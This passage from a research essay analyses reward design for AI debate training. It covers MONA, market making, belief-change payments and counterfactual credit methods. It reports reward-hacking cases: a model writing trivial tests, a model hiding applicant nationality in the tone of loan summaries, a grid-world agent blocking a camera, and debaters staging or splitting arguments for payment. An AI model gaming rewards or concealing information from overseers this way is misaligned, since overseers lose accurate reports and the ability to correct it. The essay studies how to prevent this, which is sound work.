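All of this assumes that someone can recognise a wrong objection, but wrong objections are mainly useful to judges who cannot yet tell that they are wrong. In the proof example, the judge's belief fell from 0.6 to 0.4 because the objection looked right. If the same judge had graded the moves, it would have rewarded the critic for a false statement. A grader who already knew that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4 would have graded correctly, but would have had nothing to learn from the reply.

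If the grader waited for the proposer's reply before grading the objection, the grade would depend on how well the proposer argues. The critic could then lose credit for a true objection because the proposer gave a persuasive false reply.

A more promising approach relies on alleged flaws being easier to check than to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues stopped using human labels. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a flaw. In spot checks, the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement. This worked for mathematical proofs, where experts could supply reliable initial labels, but it may be harder where experts disagree about what counts as an error. Zhang treats process reward models and judges as only proxies for a step's causal effect until someone checks them against what happens when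 the model continues from that step or from an alternative.

### Rewarding the usefulness an overseer foresees

A step reward can also take usefulness into account, as long as someone estimates it in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method of this kind, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. (The senior author was Rohin Shah, who had criticised Demski's scoring.) Instead of training a move on its whole return, MONA trains it only on the reward for that move, which has two parts:

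$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

The first part, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the move improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The learner is short-sighted, so its incentive to plan ahead comes from the overseer's approval.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several moves together earn an undeserved reward that no single move would earn. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

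In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, because the later decision did not affect the reward for the summary.

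Debates offer similar opportunities. If a proposer earns a step reward for a good clarification and learns from the sum of its rewards, it has a reason to leave something out of its opening so that the critic will attack the gap. Under MONA, the reward for the clarification isn't credited to the opening, so the proposer gains nothing from the omission.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the move, which rules out completion-based labels. Farquhar and colleagues showed why when they had a frozen model finish the loan task and used the result as approval for the summary. The hacking returned, because the model being trained learned to convey nationality in a way that influenced the frozen one. The training procedure of Kenton and colleagues may have the same weakness, because it also rewards a move according to how other moves and a verdict turn out. A critique can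 therefore earn reward through effects that no overseer would have approved.

MONA could reward a useful wrong objection if the overseer expected a good reply. Suppose approval equals the expected gain in the judge's final belief in the truth, compared with silence. An overseer who is certain that the proposer will supply the missing reason gives the objection $0.9-0.66=0.24$. The critic keeps this even if the proposer then says something useless. If the overseer expects the clarification with probability $q$, and expects the judge to stay at 0.4 otherwise, the objection beats silence when

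$$0.9q+0.4(1-q)>0.66,$$

which means $q>0.52$.

To make this forecast, the overseer doesn't need to know the missing reason, only that proposers usually explain a skipped step when challenged. The overseer may not need to know whether the claim is true either, since the wrong objection followed by a reply brought the judge closer to the truth in both the debate about 24 and the debate about 48. But a critic can still fool the overseer with a single message, because an objection that only looks likely to draw a useful reply earns the same approval as one that will. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not solve this kind of single-step hacking.

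When the overseer cannot foresee the reply, the critic gets no credit for drawing it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this kind of loss to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Similarly, if the overseer thinks an objection is false, training will discourage it even when it draws a good reply that the overseer didn't expect.

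Letting the learner look slightly further ahead might recover some of this loss. Farquhar and colleagues tried different horizons in a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly while looking only one step ahead. With noisier approval, it had to look further ahead to succeed, but if it looked too far ahead it learned to block the camera. In a debate, a horizon of two moves would credit the objection with the reward for the proposer's reply, but not with anything later. But it would also give the critic a reason to provoke replies that merely look good to the overseer.

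## Paying for changes in belief

Under MONA, an overseer has to predict how useful an objection will be to the judge. A belief-change reward is instead based on the measured change in the judge's belief. In the proof example, the judge's belief goes from 0.6 to 0.4 after the critic's objection, then to 0.9 after the proposer's reply. Rewarding movement in either direction gives the critic 0.2 and the proposer 0.5. Rewarding movement towards the truth and penalizing movement away from it gives the critic −0.2 and the proposer 0.5.

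So a wrong but useful objection earns credit only if the reward ignores the direction in which the judge's belief changes, and then a misleading objection that nobody answers earns just as much. Rewarding changes in a forecast of the judge's final belief comes closer to giving the useful objection the credit it deserves, but it has other problems.

### Buying the truth from a liar

Katja Grace, in *How to buy a truth from a liar*, considers how to get the answer to a yes-or-no question from someone who knows a lot of evidence but whom you don't trust. You can check that each piece of evidence is real, but not that you have seen all of it, so they could probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggests paying them every time you change your mind within a set period. If they leave you with the wrong answer, they miss a payment, because showing you the rest of the evidence would have changed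 your mind again.

You could cheat by changing your mind privately and keeping the money. To prevent this, Grace ties your stated belief to an action or a bet, which you commit to if the period ends without further evidence.

Suppose only one such expert speaks in the proof example, and the judge counts as believing the claim whenever its probability is above 0.5. If the expert supplies the missing reason at once, the judge goes from 0.6 to 0.9, which is not a change of mind, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert first points out that 2 × 6 = 12, which is not divisible by 8, and only then explains why this doesn't matter, the judge changes its mind twice. The rules allow this because the fact about 2 and 6 is true. The judge ends at 0.9 either way, but the expert is rewarded twice for taking the longer route.

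According to Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), Paul Christiano considered Grace's proposal but eventually rejected it because a far-sighted liar would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect more money. Splitting earns more only when some of the evidence raises the belief and some lowers it. Suppose the payment is the distance the belief moves, and the liar knows five facts that each raise the belief by 0.1 and five that each lower it by 0.1. Showing all ten together earns nothing because they cancel out, but alternating between the two kinds earns 1.0. Finer splitting increases the payment further. If each of $N$ pieces moves the belief up or down at random by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the typical net change stays about the same as $N$ grows, but the total distance grows like $\sqrt{N}$.

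### Movement towards the truth

Penalizing movement away from the truth removes the gain from detours. In the proof example, the proposer receives a total of −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, the same as for giving the missing reason at once.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general result about payments like these in 1999. Their subject was reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to help a learner. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add

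$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the strategies that were best for a learner maximising its total reward are still best afterwards.

A short debate needs no discount, so $\gamma=1$. Suppose the critic's reward is the judge's belief in the truth at the end of the debate, and let the potential be the judge's belief in the truth at each point. Shaping replaces the single final reward with a reward for each change in that belief. These rewards add up to the final belief minus the starting belief, which is already fixed when the critic speaks. If the critic receives all the rewards from its own move onward, it gets 0.3 for objecting and an average of 0.06 for staying silent. The difference is 0.24, the same as with the final reward, so the critic should object.

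A myopic critic considers only the payment for its own move, so it compares −0.2 with 0 and stays silent. Looking further ahead doesn't help if the +0.5 goes to the proposer, because the critic never receives it. The theorem applies to a learner that collects all the payments, so it doesn't apply when each debater receives payment only for its own moves. It also doesn't cover payments for movement in either direction, because those total 0.7 with the detour and 0.3 without it.

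Some prediction markets pay traders for movement towards the truth. Under Robin Hanson's market scoring rules, traders announce probabilities one after another. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of its own announcement minus the score of the one before. With a logarithmic score and an event that happens, the payment is

$$\log p_t-\log p_{t-1}.$$

If the judge's beliefs in the proof example were announcements of this kind, the objection would score −0.41 and the reply 0.81. The total still depends only on the judge's first and last beliefs.

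### Speaking at once or waiting

A trader in such a market also has to decide when to trade. Suppose two traders have each taken a noisy reading of the same temperature. Their readings are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the other is public, so a trader who waits may find that the price has already moved. Now suppose two coins are tossed, each trader sees a different one, and the market is on whether they match. The coins are complements, meaning each is worth more once the other is known. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict a match, so whoever trades last collects the whole payment.

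Yiling Chen and colleagues analysed markets that use the logarithmic rule in 2010. They found that traders immediately reveal what they know if their signals are independent given the outcome, as with two separate readings of one temperature. If the signals are independent outright, as with the coins, revealing everything immediately is not an equilibrium, and traders may bluff or hold back. In 2016, Chen and Bo Waggoner defined substitutes and complements more generally and showed that substitutes correspond to equilibria in which traders reveal everything as early as possible, and complements to equilibria in which they delay as long as possible.

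An objection and its reply look like complements. The proposer earns 0.3 for giving the missing reason unprompted, but 0.5 for giving it after an objection has lowered the judge's belief to 0.4. So a proposer paid for moving the judge's belief should withhold the reason and hope for an objection. If the payments are for movement towards the truth, the critic has no incentive to object, since it would lose 0.2 by doing so. If the payments are for movement in either direction, both debaters gain by staging the objection and reply.

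The comparison with markets is limited, though. A trader knows what it has seen whether or not anyone else speaks, and the theory is about when the trader will choose to reveal it. The objection about the factor of 8 is useful only for the reply it prompts. If the proposer skipped the step through carelessness, it wasn't waiting to reveal anything, so the results on timing don't apply.

### Forecasting the judge's final belief

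Rewarding movement towards the truth requires someone who knows the truth. One alternative is to use the opinion the judge would eventually reach. In Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), two people who disagree bet on what a judge would conclude after hearing them out. The judge listens only if they will bet at odds far enough apart for the judge to profit from the difference, which pays for the judge's time. Otherwise the judge learns the odds at which they agree. The two people can settle disputes about intermediate claims in the same way.

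A critic that expects its objection to fail would not bet on it. If both debaters in the proof example foresee how the exchange would end, they settle on odds of 0.9, and the judge benefits from the missing reason without hearing it. But a critic that suspects a gap and doesn't know how the proposer would fill it can't make this forecast.

Hubinger's proposal, called market making, trains a model to forecast the human's final opinion. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

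1. A forecaster, $M$, reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives a probability $p_t$ that the human will answer yes at the end.
2. An adversary, $Adv$, writes an argument meant to make the forecaster's next prediction as different as possible from $p_t$.
3. They repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p_H$.

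The losses, which the two models try to minimise at each step, can be written as

$$L_{M,t}=-p_H\log p_t-(1-p_H)\log(1-p_t),$$

$$L_{Adv,t}=-\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

The forecaster does best by predicting the human's final probability exactly, and the adversary does best by moving the prediction as far as it can. Only the forecaster is deployed after training.

The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If "yes" shares cost $p$ and the trader can raise the probability to $p'$, buying them beforehand earns an expected profit of $(p'-p)/p$ per dollar. If the trader can instead lower the probability to $p'$, buying "no" shares earns $(p-p')/(1-p)$ per dollar. The profit grows with the size of the change, so a price that does not move suggests that no available manipulation would change it. In debate, those manipulations are arguments.

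Both models have to be myopic. A far-sighted adversary could release its information in small pieces, as in Christiano's objection. A far-sighted forecaster might steer the human towards an opinion that is easy to predict, since its predictions can affect how the debate goes.

In the proof example, suppose an untrained forecaster accepts each argument at face value, so its predictions equal the judge's current beliefs. A far-sighted adversary would make the wrong objection, then correct it, and earn 0.7. A myopic adversary can earn 0.2 with the objection or 0.3 with the missing reason, so it gives the reason straight away. The objection is unnecessary because one model argues for both sides and already knows the reason.

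### Two speakers and one forecaster

Market making can be adapted to a proposer and a critic by having the forecaster predict the judge's final belief after every move and rewarding each debater by how far its own move shifts the prediction. A forecaster that expects the critic to stay silent starts at 0.66. After the objection, it predicts the reply and raises its forecast to 0.9. The critic's reward is 0.24, the amount the objection adds to the judge's final belief, and the reply gets no reward because the forecaster already expected it. In the debate about the false claim that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 48, the mistaken objection lowers the forecast from 0.5 to 0.1, so its reward is 0.4.

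| What the rule pays for | Claim about 24: objection | Claim about 24: reply | Claim about 48: objection | Claim about 48: reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement in the judge's belief | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Movement towards the truth | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Any movement in the forecast, if the forecaster expected silence | 0.24 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Any movement in the forecast, if the forecaster expected the objection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

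This result doesn't last, because the forecaster learns too. Once the critic objects every time, the forecast for the claim about 24 starts at 0.9 and nobody earns anything. Silence would then be surprising, so it would lower the forecast to 0.66 and earn the critic 0.24. If the critic objects with probability $q$ and the forecaster knows this, the forecast before the critic's turn is $0.66+0.24q$. Objecting then earns $0.24(1-q)$ and silence earns $0.24q$. These are equal when $q$ is one half, so the critic learns to object half the time, regardless of how useful the objection is.

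Paying the critic for moving the forecast towards the truth, and charging it for moving the forecast away, would fix this. Silence would then earn $-0.24q$, and objecting would earn 0.24 more than silence at every value of $q$, even when the forecaster fully expected the objection and the payment for it was zero. But this scheme would again require knowing the truth.

Hubinger expected lies to disappear from market making. The adversary at each step could question a saved copy of its earlier self, or inspect that copy's internal workings, and would earn a reward for exposing a lie. The adversary should eventually learn that lies always get caught and so don't change the final answer. In a debate with two speakers, a lie that gets caught can still change the final answer. The objection about the factor of 8 changes the judge's final belief because the proposer catches the mistake.

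### Shah's coins

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah doubted that training would lead even the original version to the truth. In Shah's counterexample, the question is how many of a large number of tossed coins came up heads. Both models can see every coin, but the human can look at only one per argument. The human answers with the number of heads seen so far plus half the unseen coins.

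Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and time for ten arguments. If the adversary reveals a random coin each time, the human will typically see six heads and answer 6 + 990/2 = 501. A good forecaster predicts about 501 from the start, because its task is to predict the human's answer rather than the true number of heads. It can't know which coin comes next, so each reveal shifts its prediction by about half a head. The adversary earns nearly 5 over the debate, and the human's answer is wrong by about 99. If the forecaster had reported the human's settled answer from the start, and no argument could change it, the adversary would have earned nothing.

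Hubinger answered that the adversary need not reveal the coins one at a time, because it can cite the forecaster's own predictions as evidence. Shah agreed that this would help if the human trusted those predictions, but thought the adversary could still do better by revealing a random coin on some turns and nothing on others, so that the forecaster never knew what the human would see. Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the right sense, which requires it to treat the forecaster as fixed and ignore how its own behavior affects the forecaster's training.

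Shah asked how anyone would train a model to do that. Hubinger conceded that an ordinary myopic training method only avoids rewarding the wrong behaviour. Guaranteeing the right behaviour would require further constraints, such as overseers who inspect the model, and it was "still pretty unknown" whether these would work. Shah guessed that training on the coin problem would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data, but that debate should converge to its equilibrium because it is a zero-sum game.

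The critic that objects half the time suggests that Shah's worry is justified, at least with two speakers. That critic does treat the forecaster as fixed. When the forecast is 0.9, staying silent gets more reward than objecting, so a simple learner will gradually stop objecting without reasoning about anyone's training.

Shah also argued that market making requires more of the human than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the human in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments. If the question is the sum of a long list of numbers and the human can add only two at a time, two debaters can keep halving the list until they reach the numbers they disagree about, so doubling its length adds only about one more step. In market making, the adversary would have to go through the whole list. Hubinger suggested that the adversary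 could cite the forecaster's predictions for the two halves and let the human add them. Shah replied that such citations can be circular. The adversary might justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing a prediction that 8 − 5 = 2, then justify that by citing 2 + 5 = 8.

Even a perfectly stable forecast may be wrong. Another commenter, Ofer, imagined an adversary whose first argument pushes the human to an extreme view and persuades them not to read anything else. The forecaster could then predict the human's final answer very accurately.

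### Valuing each move at the end

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions. It begins with a problem for any payment based on immediate effects. Suppose a seller of information knows a persuasive claim and some context that weakens it. The claim alone raises the buyer's probability for some event from 0.1 to 0.4, but with the context the probability rises only to 0.2, so the seller earns more by leaving the context out.

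Their solution is to delay the valuation until the debate is over. After each contribution $x_n$, the judge records the action $a_n$ it would take if nothing more were said. At the end, the judge uses everything it has heard to estimate how much each contribution improved that action. If $U$ is the value of an action and $c_n$ is the cost of the contribution, the reward is

$$R_n=\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_n)-U(a_{n-1})\mid x_1,\dots,x_N\big]-c_n.$$

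Suppose the judge in the proof example states a probability $x$ that the claim is true, with a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if it is true and $x^2$ if it is false. To a judge whose final belief is 0.9, stating $x$ looks worse than stating 0.9 by $(x-0.9)^2$. The opening's 0.6 is therefore worse by 0.09, and the 0.4 after the objection is worse by 0.25. Before costs, the objection earns −0.16 and the reply earns +0.25. This scoring doesn't require anyone to know the truth, and the wrong objection still loses credit even though it was useful.

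In theory, the objection should never be needed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let any number of copies of the same model, all with the same knowledge, contribute in turn. They prove that at equilibrium the first copy gives a contribution that no later copy can profitably extend, and the others stay silent. The proof with the gap doesn't meet this condition, because another copy could earn 0.09, minus costs, by adding the missing reason. The first copy should therefore write the complete proof. The number of contributors has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

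The result is less reassuring when defending the truth costs a lot. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a correct argument and a misguided refutation of it both cost little to make, but answering the refutation costs 100. Nobody makes the correct argument, because the refutation would defeat it and costs too much to answer. A bad objection can thus do harm even if nobody raises it. They hope to show that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not proved it.

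### Trials with language models

The first attempts to run market making with language models left out the rewards for changes in belief. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course, showed that openly available models could play the roles, but Holmes had not yet implemented the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger trial with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each run, the same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The run ended after ten judgements, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

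Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five tests of factual, moral and commonsense questions. The Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. The GPT and Llama averages rose by 2.7 and 5 points on a test of common misconceptions and by less than 2 points on three others, but fell by about 1 point on questions about justice. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model gained between 11 and 18 points, while OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five tests. In some comparisons, market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

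These results don't show whether rewarding changes in belief works. The trader followed an instruction to shift the probability and was not trained with a reward for doing so. The market maker also gave its own answer to the question instead of predicting a human's final opinion. Some of the improvement may have come from letting it answer again, since Gho and colleagues used its first answer as the baseline. The stopping rule can also miss a gradual change. It counts the sequence 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 as settled, even though the market maker has gone from leaning towards the claim to leaning against it.

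## Comparing the debate with and without the move

A reward for moving the forecast stops crediting a useful objection once the forecaster learns to expect it. Counterfactual credit avoids this problem by scoring a move as the result with it minus the expected result without it, or with another move in its place.

Comparing the debate with and without a move separates the move's contribution from everything else that affected the result, but we still have to choose which result to measure. In the proof example, the objection's credit compared with silence is +0.24 if the result is the judge's final belief in the truth, and −0.24 if it is the critic's own success.

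### Difference rewards

The idea comes from research on large groups of learning programs, such as routers that send data through a network. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), asked how to reward each program so that the whole group does well. If every program is rewarded with the group's score, $G$, it is hard for a program in a large group to learn how its own choice affected $G$. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which motivate people better in a small company than in a large one, where an employee can't see how their work affects the share price.

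They proposed subtracting the score the group would have had if this one player had made some fixed default move:

$$D_i = G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i).$$

Here $z$ is everyone's moves, $z_{-i}$ is everyone's moves except player $i$'s, and $c_i$ is the default. Player $i$ can't change the second term, so any move that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. If the default is to do nothing, $D_i$ measures how much the player's presence added to $G$. Wolpert and Tumer named this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film.

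They also considered comparing a player's move with its average move, which usually gives a clearer signal. The difficulty is that a player rewarded in this way changes its behaviour, which changes the average. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided this difficulty with a method called COMA, which they tested on units fighting together in the video game StarCraft. A network learns to estimate the expected return $Q$ for any combination of moves, and each player's advantage is

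$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u})=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big).$$

The sum averages the return over the moves player $a$ might have made, weighting each by how likely the player was to make it given what it had seen, $\tau^a$. The other players' simultaneous moves, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$, stay fixed. Subtracting this average doesn't change the expected direction of learning, so the average can shift during training without doing harm.

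In the proof example, a critic rewarded this way for the judge's belief in the truth keeps learning to object, no matter how often it already objects.

### What to remove along with the objection

In a debate, later moves depend on earlier ones, so "without the objection" can mean several things. If we delete the objection from the finished transcript but leave the reply, the judge still finds the missing reason in the reply and reaches 0.9. The objection then gets no credit, even though the proposer would probably not have written the reply without it.

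*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) goes to the other extreme and resets everything the move affected, as if the move "had never existed". That removes the reply too and leaves the judge at 0.6, so the objection earns 0.3. But this ignores the chance that the proposer would have explained the step anyway. To get 0.24, we have to remove the objection and let the proposer take its next turn without having seen it.

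| What replaces the actual debate | Judge's final belief in the truth | Objection's credit for the judge's accuracy | Objection's credit for the critic's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic is silent and the proposer responds to that | 0.66 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| The critic makes its average move, objecting half the time | 0.78 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| The same transcript without the objection | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
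| The same transcript without the objection or the reply | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| The critic asks for the missing reason | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that a polite question would have drawn the same clarification. The wrong objection is then worth no more than the question, and each is worth 0.24 more than silence. If a critic objects, asks or stays silent with equal probability, objecting and asking each have an advantage of 0.08 and silence has −0.16. Training would discourage silence but wouldn't teach the critic to prefer the honest question. Teaching that preference requires a separate penalty for false statements.

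### Rerunning the debate from the same point

COMA predicts what other moves would have led to. With language models, it is often possible to try them instead. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3. It returns to the recorded text just before a message, substitutes another message, runs the rest of the exchange and compares the final rewards. (Kenton and colleagues' training procedure also resamples a single turn from a fixed transcript.)

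At each point, C3 samples $n$ alternative messages from the current model. It continues the exchange $c_j$ times from alternative $a_j$ and averages the final rewards to get $\hat Q_j$. The credit for $a_j$ is this average minus a baseline, which is the average for the other alternatives, weighted by their number of continuations:

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{C-c_j}\sum_{k\neq j}c_k\hat Q_k,\qquad C=\sum_k c_k.$$

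Suppose C3 samples two messages from the critic that objects half the time, and one of them is the objection. If the other is silence, the objection's credit is 0.24, apart from sampling error. If the other is the same objection, its credit is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average credit is 0.12, the same as the true advantage.

The sampling error can be large. Suppose the judge casts a single yes-or-no vote, choosing the true answer with a probability equal to its final belief. With four continuations of each alternative, the standard error of the difference between objecting and silence is about 0.28, which is larger than the 0.24 we want to detect. Reducing the error to 0.12 takes about 22 continuations of each. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that C3 needs more computation as the exchange gets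 longer and the number of messages grows.

C3 is unbiased only if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues express this condition as

$$\mathcal L(Y_{>u},R\mid do(a_u=a),\tau_{<u})=\mathcal L(Y_{>u},R\mid do(a_u=a),S_u).$$

The left side is the distribution of later messages $Y_{>u}$ and final reward $R$ when someone inserts message $a$ after the recorded text $\tau_{<u}$. The right side is the same distribution given the complete state $S_u, including anything the record leaves out. The two sides are equal in a debate between models that read only the transcript. If a debater keeps private notes that the record omits, a rerun may start from a different situation. A human judge who has read the clarification can't forget it, so each rerun needs a new judge. Choosing the judges at random from the same pool would keep the estimate unbiased but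 add noise.

Without reruns, it may be impossible to tell even whether a move's credit is positive or negative. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to debate. Suppose a critic objects in half of all debates, guided by a private cue that the transcript doesn't show, and the judge is always right. In the first case, the judge would have been wrong without those objections, and objecting in the remaining debates would have made no difference. In the second, the objections made no difference, and objecting in the remaining debates would have misled the judge. The transcripts are identical in both cases, but the average effect of objecting is +½ in the first and −½ in the second.

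### Why deleting a message biases the credit

It would be simpler to delete the message and see what happens. Chen and colleagues show that this measures something else. The agents downstream then read a text that may never occur in normal operation, and their response to it shifts the credit. If $V$ is the expected final reward given what the next agent reads, the bias $B$ satisfies

$$|B|\le \operatorname{osc}(V)\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{present}},P_{\text{deleted}}).$$

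The first factor is the range of $V$. The second is the most that deleting the message changes the probability of any event under the distribution of texts. If an agent never sends an empty message, the second factor is close to one. More reruns reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

The bias is the same for every alternative at a given point, so it doesn't change their order. In the proof example, comparing with an empty message gives the objection 0.24 and silence 0, which are both 0.12 higher than their advantages of 0.12 and −0.12. The bias differs from point to point, however, so it distorts comparisons of credit across turns or debaters. Chen and colleagues estimated it at each of 150 points in a three-agent exchange. At the 52 points where the deleted message mattered most, deletion changed the reward by an average of 0.20, ignoring sign, although some of that must be sampling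 noise.

In our example, the critic stays silent half the time, so silence is a fair comparison. If a critic must always write something, the judge has never seen a debate with an empty critique, so another critique is the safer comparison.

### How well reruns work

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on mathematics problems with a pair of agents, one that writes a plan and one that follows it to write the solution. They ranked alternative plans by how often each led to a correct answer in 16 fresh continuations. C3's ranking, which used only four continuations per plan, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A network trained on the same data to predict each plan's value had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference, and it still fell short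 of C3 when given two or four times as much data.

This comparison is less reliable in longer exchanges. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message into halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for the pair, 0.46 when the same two agents took two turns each, and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents, mainly because the opening message has less effect on the final answer when many others follow it. The comparison could be unreliable for an early objection in a long debate for the same reason.

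When Chen and colleagues trained the pair with C3 and limited each message to 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 8.28 percentage points higher than with MAGRPO, which gives every message in an exchange the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, C3 scored 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. The evidence that C3 ranks messages well is stronger than the evidence that it produces much better models.

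All the agents in these experiments had the same goal, a correct final answer, but debaters have different goals. If a critic's reward is its share of the judge's votes, estimating that reward more accurately only discourages the useful objection more reliably.

### Removing a whole agent

Some methods use comparisons that take less compute. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, gives the Thinker the reward for the joint answer minus the reward the Solver gets by answering alone. It can't calculate the Solver's credit this way, because without the Solver there is no answer. In a debate, one could likewise remove the critic but not the proposer.

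CCPO requires that the solo answer not depend on what the Thinker wrote in the joint run, because subtracting it could otherwise bias the training. This is another reason not to delete an objection and keep its reply, since the reply depends on the objection. Compared with giving both agents the joint reward, CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 points across four models, but it used more computation. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a smaller set of competition problems.

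*MADA-RL* (2026) makes an even rougher comparison. Its critic reads several models' answers, then gives its own. The critic's reward is twice its accuracy, plus a term for length, minus twice the average accuracy of the answers it read. A correct critic therefore gets the most reward when the other models were wrong. But the method scores only the critic's own answer, so a wrong critique that helped another participant would get no credit.

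A method in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the case of an objection because it values a query, which is useful only for the information it brings back. The method sets up cases with the same hidden facts, runs each one with and without the query, and credits the query with the difference minus the opportunity cost. A debate could subtract a similar penalty for the judge's time. The objection about the factor of 8 would then be worth making only if the penalty for reading the exchange were less than 0.24.

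### Wrong messages that help

Comparisons like these show that wrong messages can be useful in practice. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had five copies of a model propose answers to a problem. A sixth copy, the integrator, read the proposals and gave a final answer. Yang and colleagues then reran the integrator with one proposal missing. They define the value of message $m_i$ in a pool $P$ as

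$$\tau_i=\mathbb E[Y(P)]-\mathbb E[Y(P\setminus\{m_i\})],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the integrator is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In one problem about rolling metal, all five proposals gave wrong answers, but one that answered 1.73 mm contained a formula that leads to the correct 7.00 mm. This proposal helped the integrator, which was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five proposals and in none of 20 runs without it. A different wrong proposal did a lot of harm. When Yang and colleagues removed that one instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 runs.

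With Google's Gemma model, Yang and colleagues picked 73 wrong proposals that had seemed helpful and tested each with 20 new runs. They confirmed 34, where they would have expected at most 11 to 21 false confirmations. The average benefit was about a third of the original estimate, a drop one would expect because they had picked the most promising cases. The result also depended heavily on one of the five sets of problems, and OpenAI's gpt-oss model showed little sign of the effect. The proposals were wrong answers, and the integrator could take a useful formula straight from them, so they are an easier case than an objection that helps only through the reply it draws.

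### Separating the objection from the reply

The credit of 0.24 combines the harm the objection did by misleading the judge with the good it did by drawing a reply. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, developed a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. In their example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. A comparison might show that suggesting treatment E would have led to a better result, but only because the clinician would have overridden it, which wouldn't make E a better suggestion.

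The method compares three scenarios. In the first, the AI suggests E and everyone responds. In the second, it suggests C, as it actually did. In the third, it suggests C, but the clinician acts as they would have in the first scenario. The difference between the third and the second is the effect that passes through the clinician.

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the total effect into the part that passes through the agents' later actions and the part that passes through the state of the world. In one simulated case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at one step would have given a 0.82 probability of success. How the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards accounted for 0.374 of this, and the effect on the patient's condition accounted for 0.446.

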